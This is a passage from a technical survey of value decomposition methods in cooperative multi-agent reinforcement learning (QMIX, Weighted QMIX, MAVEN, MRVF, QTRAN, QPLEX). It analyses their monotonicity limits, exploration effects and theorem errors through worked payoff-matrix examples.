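Training probably leads to the wrong joint action because A has the lowest average payoff against a random teammate. If the mixer is still close to a weighted sum early in training, it pushes A's utility below the others, as VDN would. VDN chooses wrongly even with perfect optimisation, because the best-fitting sum of utilities gives −6.2 when both agents play A and −3.6 when both avoid it.

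More flexible value decomposition methods can still get stuck in local minima. *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* (2022) proves that in some one-step games, value decomposition converges to a suboptimal policy from some starting parameters, even if it can represent every function that satisfies IGM.

### When the exact fit fails too

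The projection itself fails if each agent has a fourth action, D, which is as safe as B and C. Nine joint actions now have a payoff of 0, six have −12 and one has 8. If both agents rank A first, the fit must give −4.8 to every joint action except the best one, and the error is 518. If both rank A last, the fit gives about −9.1 to the seven joint actions that include A and 0 to the rest, and the error is 343. The second fit is closer, so the projection now makes both agents avoid A.

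With k actions per agent, the two errors are

- 288(k − 1)²/(k + 1) if both rank A first
- 800(k − 1)/(2k − 1) if both rank A last.

The first grows without limit, because each new safe action adds more joint actions whose value of 0 the fit gets wrong. The second never exceeds 400, because it comes from a single good joint action among bad ones. Adding safe actions therefore favors the wrong fit, even though the best policy stays the same.

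Higher rewards for safe actions have the same effect. With three actions, raising the reward for avoiding A from 0 to about 0.65 is enough to reverse the projection's choice. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives an example where the reward is 3 if both agents play B and 5 if both play C. The paper compares all rankings and finds a mean squared error of 36.22 for a fit that leads the team to the reward of 5, and 45.56 for the closest fit that leads it to the reward of 8.

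Better optimisation could therefore, in principle, lead QMIX to the right joint action in the original game, but not in these variants, where optimising the training objective leads to the wrong one.

### Exploration sets the weights

Real training doesn't treat all joint actions equally. QMIX draws its batches from a replay buffer, so a joint action affects the loss in proportion to how often the agents took it. In a one-step game, training minimises

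Σ_u π(u) (y(u) − Q_tot(u))²,

where π(u) is the share of joint action u in the data and y(u) is its payoff. Changing how the agents explore can therefore change the closest fit, even if the payoffs and the mixer stay the same.

The original three-action game is close to the point where the team's choice changes. With uniform data, each agent plays A a third of the time, and the closest fit leads the team to the payoff of 8. If each agent plays A less than about 31.6% of the time, the closest fit leads to a safe action instead.

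Once the agents prefer a safe action, epsilon-greedy exploration pushes the data far past this point, because each agent then plays A only with probability epsilon/3. The fit therefore favours the 8 only if epsilon exceeds about 0.95. At an epsilon of 0.05, both agents try A together about once in 3,600 steps. But if they already prefer A, each plays it at least a third of the time at any epsilon, so the closest fit preserves that preference.

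*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* calls such a choice a stable point. In its model of training, the current choice determines the weights, the weights determine the closest fit, and the fit determines the next choice. A joint action is stable if, once chosen, it keeps being chosen. The paper also proves that the fitted value of the current choice approaches its true payoff as exploration vanishes. The team can therefore estimate the payoff of its current choice accurately and still undervalue a better one.

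This resembles relative overgeneralisation. At an epsilon of 0.05, an agent that tries A with a teammate who prefers B earns about −11.7 on average, compared with −0.2 for playing B. With uniform data, however, the closest fit favours A even though A has the worst average payoff in the three-action game, so the projection doesn't simply compare averages. QMIX can therefore avoid the error in principle, even where an independent learner that compares averages could not.

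Less exploration can also correct the team's choice. In the two-action game with payoffs of 6, 0, 8 and 10, the closest monotonic fit is wrong because agent 1 plays A too often. Once agent 1 has learned to prefer B, it plays A only when it explores. If both agents use the same epsilon, the fit switches to the best joint action when epsilon falls below 0.2.

Son and colleagues saw a similar effect in the Gaussian Squeeze task. Ten agents each choose how much of a resource to use, and the reward is highest when their total is close to a target. How much one agent should use depends on how much the others use, so the payoff is non-monotonic. VDN and QMIX both reached the optimum when exploration decreased over time, but did much worse when the agents acted randomly throughout training. A monotonic function can be accurate near the final policy without fitting all the action combinations that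 random agents produce.

### What MAVEN proves about exploration

Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *MAVEN*, studied the effect of exploration on QMIX more generally. Their first theorem covers uniform data and games in which the best joint action pays R + δ, b others pay 0, and the remaining a pay R. It states that QMIX chooses an action worth only R whenever

0 < δ ≤ R (√(a(b + 1)/(a + b)) − 1).

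For two agents with three actions each, a is 6 and b is 2, so the limit is R/2. If the safe payoff is 10, the best joint action could pay as much as 15 and QMIX would still miss it. Mahajan and colleagues use a milder example:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10.4 | 0 | 10 |
| **B** | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **C** | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Their proof compares only fits with a particular symmetric form, and some fits without that form are closer. Its conclusion still holds for two agents with three actions each over the whole stated range. In the example, the closest fit that makes both agents play A has a squared error of 120, while one that makes both play C has a squared error of about 67.

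The network that Mahajan and colleagues trained chose C for both agents but assigned that joint action a value of 11.87, more than any payoff in the game. The projection onto all monotonic functions can't exceed the largest payoff, because its values are averages of payoffs. The standard mixer can, because it can't represent the fact that when one agent plays C, the other's choice is irrelevant. It had learned values of 8.95 and 8.99 for the joint actions in which one agent plays A and the other C, and 6.08 for both playing A. The mixer's inequality then requires a value of at least 8.95 + 8.99 − 6.08 = 11.86 for both playing C.

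The second theorem concerns epsilon-greedy exploration. Mahajan and colleagues conclude from it that, for a fixed training time, more exploration makes QMIX less likely to learn the best action. Rashid and colleagues later report this result correctly, but a later appendix to *Weighted QMIX* states that the probability of success rises with epsilon.

The theorem itself contains an algebraic error. Its limit on δ, where v is the final value of epsilon, is

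R (√(a(vb/(2(1 − v/2)(a + b)) + 1)) − 1).

Repeating the derivation of the first theorem with the new weights shows that the first a under the root should be a/(a + b). After this correction, the expression is negative for every v up to 1, so the theorem no longer covers any game. In the comparison behind the theorem, the δ at which the wrong fit wins still increases with the share of data from inferior joint actions, as Mahajan and colleagues describe.

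But that comparison assumes that the team already takes the best joint action with probability 1 − epsilon. Mahajan and colleagues chose this assumption to give QMIX its best chance of success. When it holds, exploration can only add weight to other joint actions. If the team currently prefers a safe action instead, it gets data about the best one only by exploring. More exploration can therefore help or hurt, depending on what the agents already prefer.

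Mahajan and colleagues tested QMIX on a ten-step game in which the first choice is non-monotonic and the best possible return is 13. Over 20 random starts, QMIX's median return stayed at 10, while MAVEN, which has the agents follow a shared random signal throughout each episode, reached 13. The gap may not be due to the monotonicity constraint alone, because the exploration rate epsilon fell from 1 to 0.01 within the first 100 time steps, leaving QMIX little chance to find the better path.

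On SMAC, *Weighted QMIX* extended the decay of the exploration rate, epsilon, from 50,000 steps to 1 million. It describes QMIX as brittle under the longer schedule, based on two of the easier scenarios, 3s5z and 5m_vs_6m. But in corridor, QMIX won battles only with the longer schedule. In 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the extra exploration helped none of the methods tested.

### Errors that reach earlier time steps

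In a longer task, a wrong value can cause a wrong choice even if the agents choose correctly in the state where the error occurs. This happened to VDN in the two-step game, where it took the matrix that always pays 7 because it undervalued the 8 in the other one. Rashid and colleagues report the values that both methods learned for the first choice:

| First choice | True value, discounted by 0.99 | VDN | QMIX |
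|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix that always pays 7 | 6.93 | 6.94 | 6.93 |
| Matrix with the 8 | 7.92 | about 6.35 | 7.92 |

VDN gives the best joint action in the second matrix the highest value, so it would have earned the 8 if it had gone there. By contrast, if the idealised QMIX chooses correctly in the last step, its highest value there is also correct, so errors in the other values don't affect earlier steps. The matrix with payoffs of 2, 1, 1 and 8 would therefore not distort earlier choices if it were the second step, even though three of its values are wrong. A wrong choice in the last step does affect earlier steps. Suppose agent 1 could choose between a certain reward of 1 and the three-action game with the 8. With the values that Son and colleagues' network learned, the three-action game would seem to be worth about 0.03, so the team would take the 1.

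The standard mixer can also err in the other direction. Suppose the first choice is between a guaranteed reward of 1.1 and the enemy that one shot will kill. With uniform data, the mixer's closest fit values the second option at 1.25, so the team gives up a reward of 1.1 for a reward of 1. This error should shrink as the marines explore less, because most of the data then come from the joint action they prefer.

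Rashid and colleagues also measured how accurately QMIX and VDN learn the highest value in their random matrix games, where the best joint action always gives a reward of 10. The games had two to four agents with two to four actions each. The researchers trained both methods on purely random actions, with ten runs per setting. QMIX's highest value was significantly closer to 10 than VDN's.

VDN fits the value of the best joint action much worse in larger games. With two agents and two actions each, the closest sum gives the best joint action a value of 8.75 on average. With four agents and four actions each, the average is only 5.25, barely above the mean payoff of about 5, because the single payoff of 10 belongs to one of 256 joint actions and hardly changes any agent's average. VDN can give a different joint action a higher value.

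Rashid and colleagues reported the highest value, but not how often the agents found the payoff of 10. The two are closely linked for the idealised QMIX, because a highest value below 10 means that the team has chosen wrongly. With the standard mixer, a value near 10 is weaker evidence that the team chose correctly, because the mixer can overestimate an inferior joint action, as it did in Mahajan and colleagues' example.

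## Can a monotonic mixer be trained to find the best joint action?

For every payoff, some monotonic function has its highest value at the best joint action. The simplest such function gives the best joint action its true value and all others the same lower value, and the standard mixer can approximate it arbitrarily closely. A team can therefore keep the mixer and still learn to act optimally if training leads to a function of this kind. To achieve this, researchers have changed how much each error counts, which values the mixer has to fit, and which joint actions the agents try.

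### Weighting the errors

*Weighted QMIX* keeps the projection onto monotonic functions but gives each joint action a weight w(s, u) between 0 and 1:

Π_w Q = the monotonic function q that minimises Σ_u w(s, u) (Q(s, u) − q(s, u))².

The paper proposes two rules for the weights, both with a constant α between 0 and 1:

- **Central weighting** gives the best joint action a weight of 1 and every other joint action a weight of α.
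- **Optimistic weighting** gives a weight of 1 to every joint action that q underestimates, because any of these might be the best one, and α to the rest. It resembles hysteretic Q-learning, an older method in which independent learners raise their estimates faster than they lower them.

In the three-action game, which pays 8 if both agents play A, −12 if only one does and 0 otherwise, α = 0.1 changes the errors of the best fits as follows:

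| How the agents rank A | Equal weights | Central, α = 0.1 | Optimistic, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both first | 288 | 28.8 | 52.4 |
| One first, the other last | 315 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Both last | 320 | 115.9 | 115.9 |

Rankings with A in the middle also do worse than the first row. With central weighting, the best fit gives 8 to the joint action where both agents play A and −6 to the other eight, so its error is 8 × 0.1 × 6² = 28.8.

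With equal weights, the best fit with the right ranking already has slightly less error in this game, but training got stuck in the fit where both agents rank A last. At α = 0.1, it can no longer get stuck there. The large error on the payoff of 8 has ten times the weight of the others, so the best fit with A last gives all nine joint actions the same value, about 1.8. Raising the value for both agents playing A then immediately reduces the error.

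### What the theorems require

For each rule, *Weighted QMIX* states that any value function Q has some α above 0 for which the weighted projection leads to the best joint action. The proof compares two costs. Let Δ be the gap between the best and second-best values, R the range of the rewards and N the number of joint actions. A fit that chooses the best joint action can value it correctly, so all its errors have weight α, and together they cost less than αNR²/(1 − γ)². A fit that chooses another joint action supposedly undervalues the best one by at least Δ. That error has full weight and costs at least Δ². The correct choice therefore wins if

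α < Δ² (1 − γ)² / (N R²).

The same bound also applies to optimistic weighting, because a fit that values every other joint action just below the best one overestimates all of those actions, so each has weight α.

In the three-action game, Δ is 8, R is 20, N is 9 and γ is 0, so the theorem covers values of α below about 0.018. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since 0.1 also works. For the five marines, with 248,832 joint actions, γ = 0.99 and a gap of a tenth of the reward range, the bound is about 4 × 10⁻¹². With weights that small, the mixer would learn almost nothing about most joint actions. In its SMAC experiments, *Weighted QMIX* used an α of 0.5 or 0.75, and much smaller values reduced performance considerably. The theorems therefore show that weighting can work in principle, but they don't cover the method as used in those experiments.

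### The unrestricted value network

Central weighting requires knowing the best joint action, which is what the team is trying to find. Weighted QMIX therefore trains a second value network, Q̂, without the monotonicity constraint, so the weights in its mixer can be positive or negative. Q̂ has its own agent networks, and its mixer passes the state and the utilities of the chosen actions through three hidden layers of 256 units.

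Searching for the maximum of Q̂ would mean going through all joint actions. Instead, the agents' utilities propose a joint action and Q̂ evaluates it:

y = r + γ Q̂(τ′, û′, s′),

where û′ consists of each agent's highest-utility action at the next step. Both Q̂ and the monotonic team value learn from this target, but only the loss for the monotonic team value has weights. If the proposed joint action is always the best one according to Q̂, this is ordinary Q-learning, and in the idealised setting Q̂ converges to the true optimal values. After training, the designers can discard Q̂ along with the mixer.

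The practical version of central weighting gives full weight to the agents' current choice û and to any joint action whose target y exceeds Q̂(û). Optimistic weighting gives full weight whenever y exceeds the monotonic team value. *Weighted QMIX* says optimistic weighting needs no approximation, but y is a single sample, whereas the theorem uses exact expected values. Suppose a joint action gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. Samples of 10 get full weight and samples of 0 get weight α, so the estimate q settles where 10 − q = αq. This is about 9.1 for α = 0.1 and 6.7 for α = 0.5, although the average reward is 5. With α = 0.1, a team could prefer this gamble to a certain reward of 8.

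Exploration also matters, because a joint action's influence on the loss is its weight multiplied by its frequency in the replay buffer. *Weighted QMIX* describes its weighting as separate from the exploration strategy, but this is true only of w itself. Suppose both agents in the three-action game prefer B and explore with an epsilon of 0.05. Each of the two mismatches between A and B then occurs 58 times as often as both agents playing A. With an α of 0.1, each mismatch still has about 6 times as much influence on the loss. Even if Q̂ is perfectly accurate, the best fit under central weighting keeps both agents on B, with an average weighted error of 0.10, compared with 0.47 for the best fit in which both prefer A. If all joint actions were equally common, the same weights would move the team to A.

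### Results on SMAC

The SMAC experiments in *Weighted QMIX* used both the usual exploration schedule and the long one of 1 million steps. On 3s5z and 5m_vs_6m, both weighted versions did significantly better than QMIX and the other baselines under the long schedule. On bane_vs_bane, where the team has 24 agents, they learned to win under either schedule, unlike QMIX. On 6h_vs_8z, where six hydralisks fight eight zealots, only the weighted versions learned a good policy, and they needed the long schedule to do so.

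Removing parts of the method on 3s5z and 5m_vs_6m showed that consistent performance required both the weights and Q̂. With the weights alone, the method did no better than QMIX on 3s5z and significantly worse on 5m_vs_6m.

On corridor, Weighted QMIX at first did worse than QMIX, which won battles with the long schedule. Performance improved significantly after one layer of Q̂ was changed so that a hypernetwork generated its weights from the state, so the poor result was partly due to the architecture of the extra network. It also shows a drawback of the approach, which is that the monotonic mixer learns from targets only as good as Q̂.

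### Other ways to choose the weights

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *POWQMIX*, use a separate function to mark joint actions that might be optimal:

Q_r(u) = V(s) + Σ_a λ_a(s, u) (Q_a(u_a) − max Q_a), with λ_a ≥ 0.

The terms in brackets are never positive, so Q_r can't exceed V(s), its value for the agents' current choice. The λ's can depend on the whole joint action, so Q_r can lower the value of a poor joint action without lowering those of its neighbours. A joint action better than the current choice stays at V(s). The method gives full weight to every joint action whose Q_r is at or near V(s), and weight α to the rest.

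Huang and colleagues prove that the marked set always includes the best joint action. Their proof that the team eventually chooses this action assumes that the weight α is 0 and that the team value has a unique maximum. But when α is 0, no term in the loss keeps the values of unmarked joint actions low.

Their test game changes one payoff in the three-action game, so that both agents playing C earns 7.9 instead of 0. When trained on purely random actions, QMIX and optimistic weighting both chose the joint action that pays 7.9, while central weighting and POWQMIX chose the one that pays 8. POWQMIX's monotonic team value was 8.00 for the best joint action and between 7.90 and 7.98 for all others, including those that pay −12. The weighting therefore produced the right choice by a margin of only 0.02 and left some of the other values badly wrong. POWQMIX's Q_r reproduced every payoff. Huang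 and colleagues also report better results than several other methods on a range of SMAC scenarios.

Instead of designing a rule by hand, Mei, Zhou and Lan (2023), in *ReMIX*, derive the weights by minimising regret, the expected reward that the team loses compared with an optimal policy. They minimise an upper bound on this regret. In the solution, the weight is zero if the team value overestimates the target, apart from a term that they treat as negligible. Otherwise it is a product of four factors:

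- the gap between the target and the team value
- the exponential of the gap between the optimal value and the team value
- how often the current policy reaches the joint action, relative to its frequency in the data
- a term that grows as the mixer's derivatives with respect to the utilities shrink.

If both gaps are 2 instead of 1 and nothing else changes, the weight is 2e ≈ 5.4 times as large. Optimistic weighting would treat the two cases alike. The third factor only partly addresses the exploration problem, because it favours what the current policy does, and that policy may rarely reach the best joint action. Mei and colleagues report better results than Weighted QMIX on SMAC. They give overestimates zero weight, which fits poorly with the finding in *Weighted QMIX* that a very small α hurts performance.

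A different loss function can have a similar effect. *Maximum Correntropy Value Decomposition for Multi-agent Deep Reinforcemen Learning* (2022) replaces the squared error with a loss that gives very large errors less weight. This keeps the penalties of −12 from dominating the fit. But a bad joint action and an undervalued good one can produce errors of the same size, and the loss doesn't distinguish between them.

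### How the current choice shapes the next one

Under practical central weighting, the agents' current choice affects the closest fit through both the weights and exploration, and the fit then affects their next choice. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2022) drew a diagram of these transitions in *Greedy-based Value Representation for Optimal Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. Training can end at any joint action that leads back to itself, and they aimed to make the best joint action the only such action.

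In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues generalised the idea to any part of the loss that depends on the current choice but that gradient descent does not adjust, such as the weights or the exploration policy. To test whether a joint action is stable, they fix it as the current choice, work out the weights, find the closest fit and check whether the agents choose it again. If several fits are equally close and only some preserve the choice, the joint action is weakly stable, and the team can lose it after finding it.

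Tao and colleagues give an example with a highest payoff of 4 in which the best joint action is not stable under central weighting for any α. At first sight this contradicts the theorem in *Weighted QMIX*. A game with two actions per agent shows how it can happen:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 4 | 3 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0 | 3.9 |

Suppose all joint actions are equally common, both agents currently play A, and α is 0.1:

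| Joint action | Payoff | Weight | Best fit that keeps both on A | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.91 |
| A, B | 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 3.91 |
| B, A | 0 | 0.1 | 1.95 | 0 |
| B, B | 3.9 | 0.1 | 1.95 | 3.9 |
| **Weighted squared error** | | | 0.76 | 0.09 |

The closest fit gives the same value to both joint actions in which agent 1 plays A. But agent 2 has to rank B above A, because its choice makes a large difference when agent 1 plays B. The agents therefore switch to the joint action in which agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays B, which pays 3. After that, the three joint actions with payoffs of 3 or more all have full weight, the closest fit values each of them at 3.63, and the agents keep playing the same joint action.

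A smaller α doesn't help. The best fit in which both agents choose A has an error of 7.6α, while a fit with values of 4, 4, 0 and 3.9 has an error of α. The theorem in *Weighted QMIX* is therefore false as stated. Its proof assumes that one can always raise the value of a single top-rated joint action without breaking monotonicity. Here, raising the value of both agents playing A would make agent 2 prefer A when agent 1 plays A but B when agent 1 plays B. The proof also assumes that if the agents choose a different joint action, the best one must have a strictly lower team value, which rules out ties.

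For small α, a weaker version of the theorem still holds in this game, because the best joint action is among those with the highest team value. This does little to help the agents, because they choose by their own utilities. Tao and colleagues also note that the team value in their example can have more maximisers than the utilities do, so the conflict depends on ties rather than on the choice of α. Whether the best choice is stable also depends on the data. If the agents in the two-action game already prefer A and explore independently with an epsilon below about 0.13, they both play B rarely enough for the best choice to be stable.

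### Several rounds of fitting

Making the best joint action the only stable one is hard when nobody knows which one it is. Tao and colleagues instead rule out inferior joint actions step by step, in a method called multi-round value factorisation, or MRVF. It also trains an unrestricted value network Q̂. In the first round, the monotonic mixer fits Q̂ as usual, and the agents choose a joint action û¹. In each later round k, the mixer fits only the improvement over the previous choice:

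target in round k = max(Q̂(u) − Q̂(û^{k−1}), 0).

Every joint action better than the previous choice now has a positive target, and all others have a target of 0. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with their variant of the three-action game, in which the agents earn 3 if both play B and 5 if both play C.

| Round | Targets | The agents choose | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the payoffs themselves | C, C | 5 |
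| 2 | 8 − 5 = 3 for A, A and 0 for all others | A, A | 8 |
| 3 | 0 for every joint action | any joint action | 8 or less |

In round 2, the penalties around the best joint action have disappeared, and a monotonic function can fit the targets exactly. In round 3, after the team has found the best joint action, all targets are equal and the next choice is arbitrary. MRVF therefore uses a stopping rule that compares the Q̂ values of successive choices. If the new choice's value is no higher, the agents carry out the previous choice.

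With more agents, the clipped targets may still be non-monotonic. Tao and colleagues prove that even then, an idealised mixer never settles on a joint action with the lowest target, as long as the targets are not all equal and epsilon is small enough. If it did, most of the data would come from that joint action, so its fitted value would be close to 0 and no other joint action could have a higher value. The mixer could then reduce its error by raising the value of one better joint action to its true value and giving all others the same low value. Each round must therefore improve on the last until the team reaches the optimum. The proof requires the agents to switch together to a random joint action with probability epsilon, instead of drawing random actions independently.

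The number of rounds needed could in theory approach the number of joint actions, but Tao and colleagues used three. In SMAC, the final action typically came from the second round about 20% of the time and from the third about 5% of the time.

MRVF gives up QMIX's guarantee that each agent can act using only its own observations. Each agent's network takes the whole joint action from the previous round as an input, so the agents must exchange their intended actions before every round after the first. The stopping rule also needs Q̂, which depends on all the agents' histories and, in most of the SMAC experiments, on the true state. Tao and colleagues describe the method as a form of communication. With K rounds and n agents, the computation grows with K(n + 1) instead of n.

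MRVF was tested on randomly generated risk-reward games, in which the team earns a positive reward if all agents pick matching actions and a negative, often large, reward if any agent deviates. With three agents and five actions each, 5 of the 125 joint actions earn a positive reward. QMIX usually found the smallest of these rewards, Weighted QMIX found a moderate one, and MRVF consistently found the largest. With five agents and five actions each, the other methods rarely earned a positive reward, while MRVF found the largest with high probability. With five agents and eight actions each, only 8 of the 32,768 joint actions earn a positive reward, and MRVF did better than the other methods but had difficulty reaching the optimum.

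On SMAC the differences were smaller. Counting ties within five percentage points, MRVF had the best final win rate in six scenarios, compared with four for NA²Q, three for QMIX and one for Weighted QMIX. It did only slightly better than QMIX on 6h_vs_8z, and the two had similar win rates on SMACv2. A single-round version performed almost as well as the full method on SMAC. Tao and colleagues attribute the remaining gain to the extra information agents receive about their teammates' intentions, so these results provide little evidence about whether better fitting helps.

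Their results for Weighted QMIX also need some caution. It did well on bane_vs_bane but poorly on 5m_vs_6m and 3s_vs_5z. They set α to 0.1 throughout, much lower than the values used for SMAC in *Weighted QMIX*. Tao and colleagues suggest that such weights waste data, since giving a sample little weight is almost like discarding it. They also blame independent exploration and the design of Q̂, whose mixer receives many numbers about the state and few about the actions. Performance on 3s_vs_5z improved when they changed both.

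### Exploring together

The remaining approach changes the data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) modify epsilon-greedy exploration so that agents more often try promising actions that QMIX undervalues. Suppose both agents in the original three-action game prefer B, and every exploratory action is A rather than random. The closest fit then switches to A once epsilon exceeds about 0.32, compared with 0.95 under random exploration. The new threshold is much lower but still far above epsilon's usual final value of 0.05. As long as agents explore independently, an agent that tries A will usually do so while its teammate plays something else.

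Agents that explore together avoid these mismatches. If both play A in 5% of episodes and both play B in the rest, the data contain only payoffs of 8 and 0, and a monotonic mixer can fit both. Mahajan and colleagues' MAVEN uses this principle. At the start of each episode, a separate policy samples a random signal z based on the initial state, and all agents share that signal for the whole episode. Each agent's utilities depend on both z and its history, so each value of z gives the team a different joint policy. MAVEN trains all of these policies with a monotonic mixer.

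MAVEN uses two further objectives for z. The first trains the policy that selects z on the total reward of the episode, so the policy learns to favour values that lead to good results. The second trains another network to infer z from the agents' behaviour and rewards the agents for behaviour that makes z easy to infer. Without this reward, the agents could ignore z and behave the same way in every episode.

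MAVEN requires the agents to share z before they start, but they don't need to communicate afterwards. It also depends on some value of z leading the agents to the right joint action early on. In the three-action game, if each of 16 values starts with random preferences, the chance that at least one has both agents preferring A is about 85%. For ten agents with ten actions each and a single good joint action, the chance would be about one in 600 million. Random exploration within an episode must also remain rare, or the mismatches would return. MAVEN reached the best return in the ten-step game, where QMIX usually did not. It also outperformed QMIX on corridor and 6h_vs_8z and did about as well as QMIX on easier SMAC scenarios.

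UneVEn, by Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), finds coordinated behaviour in easier versions of the task. It requires a reward that is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as successful joint actions and failed solo attempts, so that changing the weights produces a related task. If the penalty in the three-action game were −2 instead of −12, A would earn 1.3 on average against a random teammate and B would earn −0.7, so even agents that compare averages would learn to play A.

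UneVEn learns many such tasks at once by predicting each feature's future total, which it can combine with any set of weights. While exploring the original task, the agents sometimes follow policies learned for related tasks, so the data contain more successful coordination. The utilities add up as in VDN, so each agent can still choose its own action. Gupta and colleagues report that UneVEn solved tasks on which other leading methods failed. Its main limitation is that the designers must know the reward features and be able to make coordination easier by varying their weights.

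## Can a mixer represent more and still let each agent choose alone?

Most of the methods so far keep a restricted mixer and change how it is trained. Others replace it with a mixer that can represent more payoffs but still satisfies IGM. Some of these mixers can represent practically every team value that satisfies IGM. But even when a mixer can represent the team value perfectly, training can still lead to a poor joint action.

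### QTRAN: a ceiling over the joint values

Son and colleagues proposed QTRAN in the paper that named IGM. QTRAN uses separate networks to estimate the return of each joint action and to identify the best one, while QMIX's mixer does both. QTRAN's joint value network puts no constraint on how the agents' actions interact. The utilities only have to identify the joint action with the highest estimated return.

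Two conditions connect them. Write û for the joint action made up of each agent's highest-utility action, and V(τ) for a learned offset that doesn't depend on the actions:

Q_1(τ_1, u_1) + … + Q_n(τ_n, u_n) + V(τ) = Q_joint(τ, u) if u = û

Q_1(τ_1, u_1) + … + Q_n(τ_n, u_n) + V(τ) ≥ Q_joint(τ, u) for every other u.

The left side is an upper bound on the joint values, and it equals the joint value at û. The sum of the utilities is highest at û, as in VDN, so the bound is also highest there. No joint value can therefore exceed the one at û, and IGM holds.

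In the three-action game with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0, the agents' trained utilities for A were 3.84 and 4.16, which add up to 8.00, the correct payoff when both agents play A. If agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays B, the utilities add up to 6.13, while the joint network learned −12.02. The sum is about 18 too high, which the inequality allows.

Some utilities satisfy IGM but not these conditions. Suppose each agent's best action has a utility of 10 and its other action 0. If one agent deviates and this lowers the joint value by only 1, the sum of utilities falls by 10 and drops below the joint value. Shrinking all utilities by a large enough factor fixes this without changing any agent's choice, so Son and colleagues call the conditions necessary "under an affine transformation".

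Baisero and colleagues object that this shows only that some rescaling works, and Amato warns that the proofs don't show that QTRAN can represent every function that satisfies IGM. The objection matters little for choosing actions, because if separate utilities can pick out a single best joint action, some rescaled version of them meets the conditions, at least when the number of histories is finite.

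### Why penalties weaken the guarantee

QMIX's structure guarantees IGM. QTRAN instead adds two squared penalties to the usual loss, one for each condition, but its proof of IGM applies only if both conditions hold exactly. Training computes the first penalty for û at every time step in the batch, but the second only for joint actions the agents took.

Rare joint actions therefore have little influence. Suppose the joint network has learned the three-action game perfectly, but both agents still prefer B. The ceiling should be 0 when both play B and at least 8 when both play A, but it cannot meet both conditions while each agent's utility is highest for B. Suppose also that both agents play A in a share p of the data, and that both penalties have a weight of 1, as in Son and colleagues' experiments. The minimum average penalty for staying with B is then 64p/(1 + p). This minimum is 6.4 with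 uniform data, but it falls to 0.018 with an epsilon of 0.05, because the agents rarely both play A. Small errors elsewhere in the networks can easily outweigh a penalty that small.

Son and colleagues also found the inequality too loose, because a very bad joint action may have a sum almost as high as that of the best one. Their variant QTRAN-alt also requires that, whatever an agent's teammates do, at least one of that agent's actions makes the upper bound equal the joint value. They state that suitable utilities always exist for this condition too, but that is false for three or more agents.

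Suppose three agents' shared payoff drops by 1 if one of them deviates from the best joint action, by 10 if two do and by 100 if all three do. The inequality limits the drop in each agent's utility to 1. The sum of the utilities therefore falls by at most 2 if two agents deviate and at most 3 if all three do, so it can't match the payoff's drops of 10 and 100.

In 310 random games with two agents and three actions each, the basic version of QTRAN always found the best joint action, while QMIX missed it in at least 182. All methods trained on purely random actions, which is the easiest case for QTRAN's penalties. But in a predator-prey task with four predators, a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 1.5 for catching alone, the basic version never scored above zero in 10 million steps. QTRAN-alt was still improving at the end, even though its stricter condition may have no exact solution.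 Amato notes that later methods often outperform both versions.

### QPLEX: weighting each agent's shortfall

*QPLEX* (2020) introduced a mixer that satisfies IGM by construction. It first splits each agent's utility into its highest value and an advantage, which measures how far the chosen action falls short of the agent's best:

d_a(τ_a, u_a) = Q_a(τ_a, u_a) − max Q_a(τ_a, ·).

The advantage is zero for the agent's best action and negative for any other. Leaving out some rescaling, the team value is

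Q_tot(τ, u) = V(τ) + λ_1(τ, u) · d_1 + … + λ_n(τ, u) · d_n, with every λ_a > 0.

If every agent takes its best action, all advantages are zero and the team value is V(τ). If any agent deviates, at least one term is negative and none is positive, so the team value is lower. This is true for any positive weights, so the weights can depend on the joint action in any way. POWQMIX uses almost the same formula to mark promising joint actions, but QPLEX uses it as the mixer.

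To see why this covers all functions that satisfy IGM, take any such team value and let D(τ, u) be its shortfall from the maximum. Suppose m agents deviate from their best actions in u. Give each of them the weight

λ_a = D(τ, u) / (m · d_a).

Both D and d_a are negative, so the weight is positive. Each of the m deviating agents contributes D/m, so together they contribute D. Baisero and colleagues write this formula with the total number of agents in place of m, which makes the contributions sum to D only if every agent deviates.

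They also correct the use of the usual approximation theorem for continuous functions, which doesn't apply because the required weights can jump where an advantage reaches zero. A weaker theorem covers all measurable functions, which include all but pathological cases.

### A non-monotonic payoff, represented exactly

Take the payoff matrix with 2 if both agents play A, 8 if both play B and 1 otherwise. A monotonic mixer can't represent it. In QPLEX, let each agent's utility be 0 for A and 1 for B. The advantage is then −1 for A and 0 for B, and V is 8:

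| Joint action | Payoff | Advantages d_1, d_2 | Weights λ_1, λ_2 | Team value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 2 | −1, −1 | 3, 3 | 8 − 3 − 3 = 2 |
| A, B | 1 | −1, 0 | 7, any | 8 − 7 = 1 |
| B, A | 1 | 0, −1 | any, 7 | 8 − 7 = 1 |
| B, B | 8 | 0, 0 | any, any | 8 |

If agent 2 plays A and agent 1 switches from A to B, agent 1's shortfall disappears, but the weight on agent 2's shortfall rises from 3 to 7, so the team value falls. QMIX's weights depend only on the state, so they can't change when an agent switches actions.

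QPLEX can only approximate some payoffs with several best joint actions. For the enemy that one shot will kill, three of the four joint actions have a payoff of 1. QPLEX's weights are strictly positive, so its team value must be slightly lower when only one marine shoots than when both do. With weights of 0.01 and a difference of 1 between each marine's utilities for shooting and not shooting, the value for one shooter is 0.99 instead of 1. The weights can be arbitrarily small, so the error can be too.

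### One weight is enough

Baisero and colleagues asked which parts of QPLEX are necessary. The full method multiplies each advantage by two positive weights, one that depends on the joint history and one that also depends on the joint action. They proved that a single weight for the whole team is enough:

Q_tot(τ, u) = w(τ, u) · f(d_1, …, d_n) + b(τ), with w > 0.

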